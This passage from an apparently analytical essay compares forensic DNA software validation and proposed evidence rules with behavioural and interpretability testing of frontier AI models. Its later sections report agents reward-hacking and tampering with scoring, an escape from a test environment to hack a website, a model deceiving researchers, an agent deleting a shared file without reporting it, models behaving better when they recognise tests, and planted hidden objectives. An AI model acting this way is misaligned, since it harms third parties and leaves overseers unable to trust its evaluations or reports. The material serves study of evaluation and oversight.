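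PCAST found enough evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had left at least a fifth of the DNA. The sample in *Anderson* came from four people. The evidence has grown since then, partly because PCAST asked for it. In 2018, STRmix's developers and their collaborators pooled results on 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. This is a large amount of testing by people who don't work for the developer, although the developers helped to analyse the results.

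All of this work addresses PCAST's first question, whether the methods are scientifically valid. The council did not say how to answer its second question, whether the software correctly implements those methods, so the New Jersey court in *Pickett* could cite the council's report as a reason to let the defence read TrueAllele's code.

ANSI/ASB Standard 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences issued in 2020, is the newest of the four. It turns much of the earlier guidance into requirements, but a laboratory must follow it only if its accreditor or state says so.

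| | Tests on known samples | Outside review of the code | Independent testers | Retesting after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWGDAM (2015) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it could affect results |
| ISFG (2016) | Yes | Only if a court asks | No | Developers must track versions and notify users |
| PCAST (2016) | Yes | Asks if the code is correct, but not how to check | Yes | No specific rule |
| ANSI/ASB 018 (2020) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

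A program can therefore meet the forensic standards even if nobody outside the company has compared its code with its published method. When a court says TrueAllele or STRmix complies with recognised standards, it is mostly repeating that laboratories have tested the program.

### Independent verification and validation

Software engineers have a stricter standard, IEEE 1012, for programs that could do serious harm. It starts by grading each part of a system according to how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The highest of the four grades, called integrity levels, covers failures that could kill people or cause extensive financial or social loss.

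The standard requires more checks at higher levels. Reviewers examine the requirements, design, code and tests in order, confirming that each stage follows from the one before. A reviewer doing this for FST would have found a function that deletes loci and looked for the requirement it was meant to satisfy. If there was none, the reviewer would have recorded that as a finding, regardless of how the function affected the results.

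For the most critical systems the reviewers must also be independent in three ways.

- Technical independence means that they did not help build the system and form their own view of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that they, and not the developer, decide what to examine and when.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget.

A crime laboratory that validates a program it has bought is managed and funded separately from the developer, but it usually sees only the program's outputs. A defence expert who had no part in writing the code can read it, but has little managerial or financial independence. In *Caneiro*, the defence's expert had three days and no working copy of STRmix.

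Caneiro's lawyers rightly argued that a code review of this kind could not replace independent verification and validation. A defence expert samples the finished code for as long as a court order and a public budget allow, whereas an independent team follows the whole development and can ask for missing documents and wait for them.

The reply was that forensic genetics has adequate standards of its own and doesn't need one from aerospace. Judge Lemieux largely accepted this. The reply fairly describes what the field does, and it matters legally because courts usually defer to the relevant field. But the field's standards don't resolve PCAST's second question, so complying with them can't show that the code is correct.

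Cost is a better objection, because these programs have far fewer customers than an airliner has passengers. But one review could serve every case that uses the same version. If TrueAllele's code takes 850 hours to read, one reading would come to 38 minutes per case when spread over 1,350 cases, which is about how many New York ran through FST. Full verification would take much longer than one reading, but it would probably still cost less than having each defendant review the program from scratch.

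### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have been considering the different problem of what to do when no one in court can testify about the software. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. In May 2026, its members included Valerie Caproni, the judge who had ordered New York to hand over FST's code.

Rule 702's reliability test applies to an expert who relies on a program. Judge Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output through a witness who only ran the program, or with a certificate that the machine produced it. A party could therefore avoid the test by not calling an expert.

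The committee responded with proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

The proposal would not have helped Hunter Anderson, because TrueAllele's inventor testified in his case. It matters here because the committee had to specify what would make a machine's conclusion reliable without the usual witness.

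Of the 59 written comments on the draft submitted by the February 2026 deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, praised the aim but thought the wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

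### The Justice Department and the public defenders

The Justice Department opposed adopting proposed Rule 707 at all, arguing in a letter printed in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026) that the rule would be either redundant or harmful. It reasoned that Rule 702 already covers machine output that needs an expert, and that Rule 707 should not apply to output that doesn't, such as security footage or a door reader's log. The department feared that lawyers would use the new rule to challenge such routine evidence. It used the thermometers in ovens and refrigerators to show how hard it would be to say which instruments were "simple".

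Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender office in Idaho, told the committee that judges don't always insist on an expert when they should, contrary to what the argument assumes. In her experience, police officers and case agents present the conclusions of analytical software that they did not design or test and cannot explain. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if an AI tool infers from those contents who the key contacts are, she thought a court should treat the result as an expert's opinion.

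How often this happens is unclear. The department said there were only a handful of anecdotes, and in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) a witness called the scenario improbable. Owens replied that trial judges usually decide such questions without a written opinion, so a search for reported cases would miss them. Her explanation is plausible, although she names no cases in her letter. At the May meeting she pointed to examples that the committee's reporter had collected.

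In the forensic science section of its letter, which bears most directly on DNA software, the department objected to any suggestion that the other side should get access to a program to validate it independently. It argued that a general test by, say, a university is "meaningless" because each laboratory has its own equipment, staff and uses.

*People v. Hillary* showed that a laboratory must test a program under its own conditions, but outside tests can still find coding faults. A coding fault is the same in every laboratory that runs the same version, so a university could find it as well as anyone. PCAST had asked for the kind of study that the department dismissed.

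The department argued more persuasively that a crime laboratory that successfully defends its software can face the same challenge from the next defendant, while a single defeat anywhere in the country would be cited against it in every later case. This would be a burden, but so far rulings on DNA software have mostly favored the laboratories.

### Whether anyone must explain the system

The Justice Department also complained that the note accompanying the rule pointed judges towards a machine's internal processes. It argued that there are many ways to validate an output without examining those processes, and that opponents would use the note as a "wedge" to demand access to proprietary tools. A party that had only bought a tool might be unable to provide that access.

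Owens told the committee that the rule "does not mandate disclosure of proprietary source code" and would only require the court to decide whether it had enough information to judge reliability. She complained that the witness who presents the output usually can't say how the system weighed its inputs or reached its conclusion, which leaves a lawyer with nothing to cross-examine.

After reading the comments, the committee revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires advance notice. It also ordinarily requires a party to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances.

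The draft note lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the inputs were good enough, including whether the training data represented the relevant population;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent can get access, for example through a research licence;
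- whether the opponent has learned enough about "how and why the process works".

This goes further than the forensic standards do. It treats independent evaluation as a normal part of the inquiry, and an opposing party with a research licence could run the robust adversarial tests that Abebe and colleagues proposed.

The note then says that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. On its own, this would exclude nearly everything a large AI model produces, but the next lines allow an expert to support the method's reliability by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

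So the draft treats the lack of an explanation as a reason for suspicion, but lets behavioural tests resolve that suspicion without requiring the expert to know what happens inside the model. This is close to the Third Circuit's position in *Anderson*, except that the burden is on the party offering the evidence. Requiring validation in similar circumstances guards against relying on good average performance, provided that judges take "similar" seriously.

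Most machine-learning systems in use keep their weights fixed until the developer releases a new version, so an examiner who has the same version, inputs and settings can at least repeat a test. Some programs add randomness, but many repeated runs will show how much the answer varies. Reproducibility is therefore a smaller practical difficulty than the Justice Department suggested when it told the committee that nobody can perfectly reproduce a machine-learning system's output, because the machine is continuously learning.

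### What became of the rule

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised rule out for another round of comments. Members wanted to hear first from engineers and practising lawyers, especially about how to define AI and how a party could show that the AI's conclusions were reliable. They agreed unanimously to take up the revised version at a conference in the autumn. The Standing Committee, which must approve any proposal before the public sees it, met in early June with Rule 707 on its agenda for information only. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, a Bloomberg Law analysis (2026), put the earliest effective date for any version more than three years away.

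The conference planned for October was to evaluate whether the draft rule and a companion rule on faked evidence were necessary at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI.

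Until a rule passes, a judge faced with AI output and no expert has to improvise.

### England's presumption and the Post Office

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, so a prosecutor can rely on its records without first proving anything about the software.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been working properly. The requirement was not very demanding. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought section 69 was a nuisance that caught few real errors, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The common-law presumption that a machine was working properly then applied again.

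At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were liable for shortfalls, and the authorities prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

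A subpostmaster could in principle rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and defendants who asked for them often failed to get them. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried repeatedly to get more data about Horizon before a jury convicted her in 2010 and she went to prison while pregnant.

Civil litigation revealed the truth, because several hundred subpostmasters pooled their claims and finally gained access to the technical records. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained many bugs and that its first version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

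Even a much better system could have produced this disaster. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software reports a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another 20, then 52 of the 72 shortfalls, or 72%, are false. Investigators look only at branches with shortfalls, so they encounter software errors far more often than the overall error rate suggests.

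American courts are less exposed to this, because prosecutors must first show that a method is reliable, and nobody had validated Horizon the way laboratories have validated STRmix. After that first step, the American and English positions are closer. The court in *Anderson* treated the possibility of an undiscovered fault as speculation until the defence identified one, which is roughly what the English presumption does from the start. Anderson had a list of changes to the code and an offer to run the program, neither of which Misra had.

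In England, the Ministry of Justice did not open a call for evidence on replacing the presumption until January 2025. Like the American rule-makers, it had to work out how to cover software such as Horizon without making prosecutors prove that every phone and camera works. It suggested leaving out routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. New Jersey's experience with the Alcotest is a reason to doubt that breathalyser readings should be left out.

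## What behavioural tests show about frontier AI models

Behavioural tests are the AI counterpart of validation studies. A tester runs the model on a chosen set of inputs, counts the failures and uses the count to predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. That prediction is much less reliable for a frontier model than for a DNA program. But the tests do find serious problems, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September 2026 because of them.

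### One task or thousands

TrueAllele does one job, and a laboratory can describe each sample by the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and a few other measurements. The laboratory can therefore say fairly precisely which kinds of sample its studies covered. A frontier model may draft a contract for one customer and manage another's servers, and nobody has a list of everything its users will ask for.

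Developers therefore test a few abilities and generalise. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) criticises companies for testing their systems on narrow tasks and then making sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". It wants policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. NIST's reviewers had a similar worry about four-person DNA mixtures, but requests to a chatbot can differ from the test prompts in far more ways than a DNA sample can differ from the test samples.

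Many AI tests also lack an agreed right answer, whereas a laboratory knows who contributed to its test mixtures. People disagree, for example, about how much a model should tell a self-described chemistry student about a dangerous reaction. Testers have to write their own rules for such cases, and a person or another model then grades the answers, so whether a model passes can be a matter of opinion.

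A DNA program can't cheat on a test, either. STRmix has no way to look up who contributed to a test mixture, but an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps using software tools, can search the web for the answers or tamper with the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so the scores alone would overstate their ability by more than half. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

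### From ten thousand tests to a billion requests

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. By the 3/N rule, that only supports a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, a billion user requests would produce 300,000 failures.

At the same rate, New York's laboratory would have expected 0.4 failures across its roughly 1,350 FST cases. A clean test record that is reassuring for a crime laboratory is therefore not very reassuring for a product with a billion requests. To be 95% confident of averaging no more than one failure per billion requests, the developer would need to run and grade three billion tests without finding a failure.

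How much this matters depends on the failure. Users could tolerate 300,000 clumsy summaries, but even one case of real help with making a biological weapon may be too many, and no practical number of random tests can rule that out.

Testers can do better by deliberately looking for failures, much as Abebe and colleagues want defence lawyers to do with DNA software. Gray Swan, an AI safety company that publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. In one that ended in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. These competitions find weaknesses that ordinary requests would rarely expose, but their success rates don't estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

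### Rates that change with the conditions

The figure of 300,000 is also valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use, which they almost never are. For example, developers often test agents alone, while customers may run many together.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had worked. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who measured the cheating rate perfectly in single agents could therefore still be badly wrong about the rate when a customer runs hundreds of them together.

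Even for single agents, estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In Kouremetis's own tests, the gap between 41.5% and 26.1% means that the model passed by cheating in about 15% of all runs, roughly fifty times NIST's rate. NIST had warned that its figures showed what its detection tool caught and were not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

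Instructions also affect how much models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, in increasingly stern terms, their overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a sterner prompt increased cheating in four of the models. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of tools, just as a DNA program's error rate applies to a particular kind of sample.

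The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another AI model to read each run and flag cheating, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss some. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked.

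### Models that can tell a test from real use

A frontier model can detect that a scenario looks like a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with a real user. DNA software has no such ability, so TrueAllele does the same calculation whether the sample came from a volunteer or a crime scene.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect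 recognition gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

That is good but far from perfect, and many of the mistakes were false alarms. In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions and mistook them for tests about half the time. This is mildly encouraging, because if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, false alarms this frequent will lead it to behave well in much of its real work too.

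Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Another approach is to count how often a model brings up testing unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Li and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought up testing in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are minimums for how often the models recognised a test, since a model may do so without writing it down.

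Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were linked to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 29% and the 43% are not comparable, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought.

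### How much awareness changes behaviour

The blogger cheema objects that Anthropic's 43% figure does not show whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what a regulator most needs to know. The objection seems right, because the test results would still be sound if awareness only made the model add a remark about the test, but misleading if it stopped the model from deleting someone's files.

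In its system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5 (the published report on how it tested the model), Anthropic wrote that the model's internal activity seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects".

A small experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When one added sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

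This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of the tests without the sentence, in which case 34% is too low. Experiments that alter a model's internal signs of awareness avoid some of these problems, and Li and colleagues cite several that changed how models behaved.

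It is easy to work out what a large effect would do to the sampling limit. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only the tests it fails to recognise count towards N in the 3/N rule. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer would be left with these limits:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Failures still possible per billion requests |
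|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 99% | 100 | 30 million |

If the model recognises every test, a clean record puts no limit on how often it might fail in deployment, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Published measurements don't yet show which row a real model belongs in. Newer models are better at recognising tests, so the problem will probably get worse unless developers make their tests more realistic or train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test.

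### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

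This is good evidence that behavioural tests can catch a bad model. Unlike Cybergenetics' studies of TrueAllele, OpenAI's tests produced a result that went against the developer's commercial interest, so there is less reason to suspect that it skewed them. But OpenAI chose both the tests and the passing threshold, and outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model fell or whether an earlier model passed narrowly.

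OpenAI had already delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, that August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said after internal tests that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and it slowed development until it had suitable safeguards. In *Anderson*, the possibility of an undiscovered fault carried no weight until the defence could point to one. OpenAI reversed that burden and treated its own uncertainty as a reason to wait. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. This is sensible because an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI combines the test with monitoring of everything the model does internally.

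A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, so good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Bad behaviour is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues point out one exception, that a model may misbehave because it realises a simulation has no real consequences. A developer would be unwise to rely on that explanation, though, because the model could also mistake a real system for a simulation. The Hugging Face attack had a real victim, even though it began as an attempt to do well on a test.

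Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 took account of incidents like this. It raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the model, with the usual restrictions on who could use the version with fewer safeguards.

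### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed about seven weeks after the cancellation. In December 2026 it cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models on Gray Swan's tracker. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

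A 78-fold difference between models on the same scenarios is hard to attribute to chance. Gray Swan didn't build the models, and it keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised on shared files would have good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a regulator could fairly ask Google to explain the result before allowing that use.

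The low score supports a weaker conclusion, because an average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. The second possibility would be a serious problem for a customer whose work resembled that one scenario. Keeping test items private also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is in a test, although it does prevent memorising. The low score could therefore mean that OpenAI fixed whatever was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, or that it produced a model that is better at spotting this kind of test.

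Smaller differences in rank also depend on who wrote the test. Gray Swan gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same rate, 4.1%. On a benchmark of tasks with deliberate temptations, which peralice helps run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. After looking at other tasks, peralice concluded that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding obvious traps.

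These tests can justify refusing or delaying a release, or preferring one model to another for work similar to the tested tasks. They can also support approval where failures would do little harm and someone will notice them, because monitoring then keeps adding evidence from real use. They are a poor basis for approval where a single failure could be catastrophic, or where a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest that it is being checked.

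When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, it found no sign that the model was hiding messages in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. In broader tests, the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still said that auditors need techniques that don't depend solely on reading a model's chain of thought, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A model writes its own chain of thought, so one that adjusts its behaviour for an audience could adjust that text too.

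## What evidence from inside AI models can show

In *Anderson*, Judge Bove reasoned that the defence already had TrueAllele's algorithm and would learn little more from the source code. That reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier model, because nobody has the algorithm. Programmers write the code that trains the model, but that code specifies only how to adjust the weights after each batch of examples, not what procedure the adjusted weights will carry out.

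Reading the weights doesn't help much either. Nathaniel Adams could find the FST function that deleted loci because a programmer had written it down as a rule. A similar rule learned by a model would probably be spread across a huge number of unlabelled weights. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) sorted the traces that AI systems leave behind by how well investigators can analyse them. They concluded that investigators can obtain a trained model and its code with established techniques, but would need new techniques to work out the model's purpose and capabilities from them.

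Internal evidence about a model is therefore more like a laboratory result than a code review. Programmers can usually settle a disagreement about what a line of code does by reading it, but researchers who disagree about what a pattern of internal activity means have to run experiments. Their method will have an error rate, and someone has to measure it on models whose hidden behaviour is already known, just as laboratories test DNA software on mixtures they made themselves.

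### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, then passes the list through many layers that each change it. Most interpretability methods examine these lists, which are called activations.

The simplest method is a probe. Researchers collect activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum comes out high for one set and low for the other. For a new answer with activation h, the probe calculates

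score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

A probe detects whatever separates the two sets, which may not be deception. If the deceptive examples were mostly longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on new examples, especially honest answers that are unusual in some other way. Passing that check would show that the activations contain information about deception, but the model might still not use that information when answering.

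A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that searches for patterns without labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. In a Claude model that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied, one feature corresponded to numbers ending in 91 and another to numbers ending in 92.

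Checking whether the sum comes close to the original activation is easy, but checking the features' names is harder. A feature named "deception" might actually respond to crime fiction. A good name should predict which new passages will activate the feature, and suppressing the feature should change the model's output in the way the name implies.

### Changing the activations

Matthews and colleagues measured the effect of FST's hidden function by running the program with the function on and off. Researchers can do something similar to a model by changing its activations as it runs, which they call steering. They might take the activation from a prompt stating that the model is being tested, subtract the activation from a matched prompt that doesn't, and call the difference v. They then add some multiple of v to the activations during an ordinary task:

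new h = h + αv

If v represents awareness of being tested, the model should act more as it does in tests when α is positive and less so when α is negative.

Steering is a better test than a probe's accuracy because it can show that a pattern affects behaviour. But any large enough vector will disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare v with a random vector of the same size and confirm that the model still writes sensibly. Customers will also never use the steered model, and if it misbehaves, the steering may have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it.

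### Translating activations into text

The newest of the main methods, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build it from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second do this accurately.

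They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the mean is (0, 0). If the second copy produces (0.2, 0.5), the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the description captures 75% of the variance. The tools in the study captured between 60% and 80%.

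A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, or even that it means what it appears to mean. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that, for example, carried information in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that it depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

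The descriptions still contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. These were all claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. No comparable check exists for claims about what the model was planning, so nobody knows how often those are false.

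Steering can partly check whether a tool's description of a model's activation is accurate. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the tool's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were nonsense, but the result would be unlikely if the original description had nothing to do with the rhyme.

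### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the dispute over source code. Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and challenged four teams to find it.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the model, researchers planted the objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model's odd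 behaviours were all things it had learned that reward models score highly.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model, much as Anderson's lawyers could only run TrueAllele.

This result favours giving auditors more than black-box access, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. Only one team was limited to querying the model, and it may have been less skilled or unlucky. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which they needed.

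Later experiments suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams, which let researchers repeat the game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. But the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the autoencoder might just be a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

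They therefore ran the game again with tools trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, agents that could translate activations into text found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without the translation tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described as a known bias of reward models in the text translated from the activations.

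That is an advance, because an auditor may never get the training data, and a real model's fault may not come from any particular document. But an auditor that misses the problem at least 85% of the time can't establish that a model is free of it. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 15% of those models with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls only from 10% to 8.6%.

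More access didn't always help. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, where the invented documents were, did better than agents that could search all of the data. Agents with full access assumed that the fault came from later training and spent most of their time searching the later data.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single planted objective can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

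The investigator was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, so each overall figure below comes from 896 attempts.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
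| Having the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
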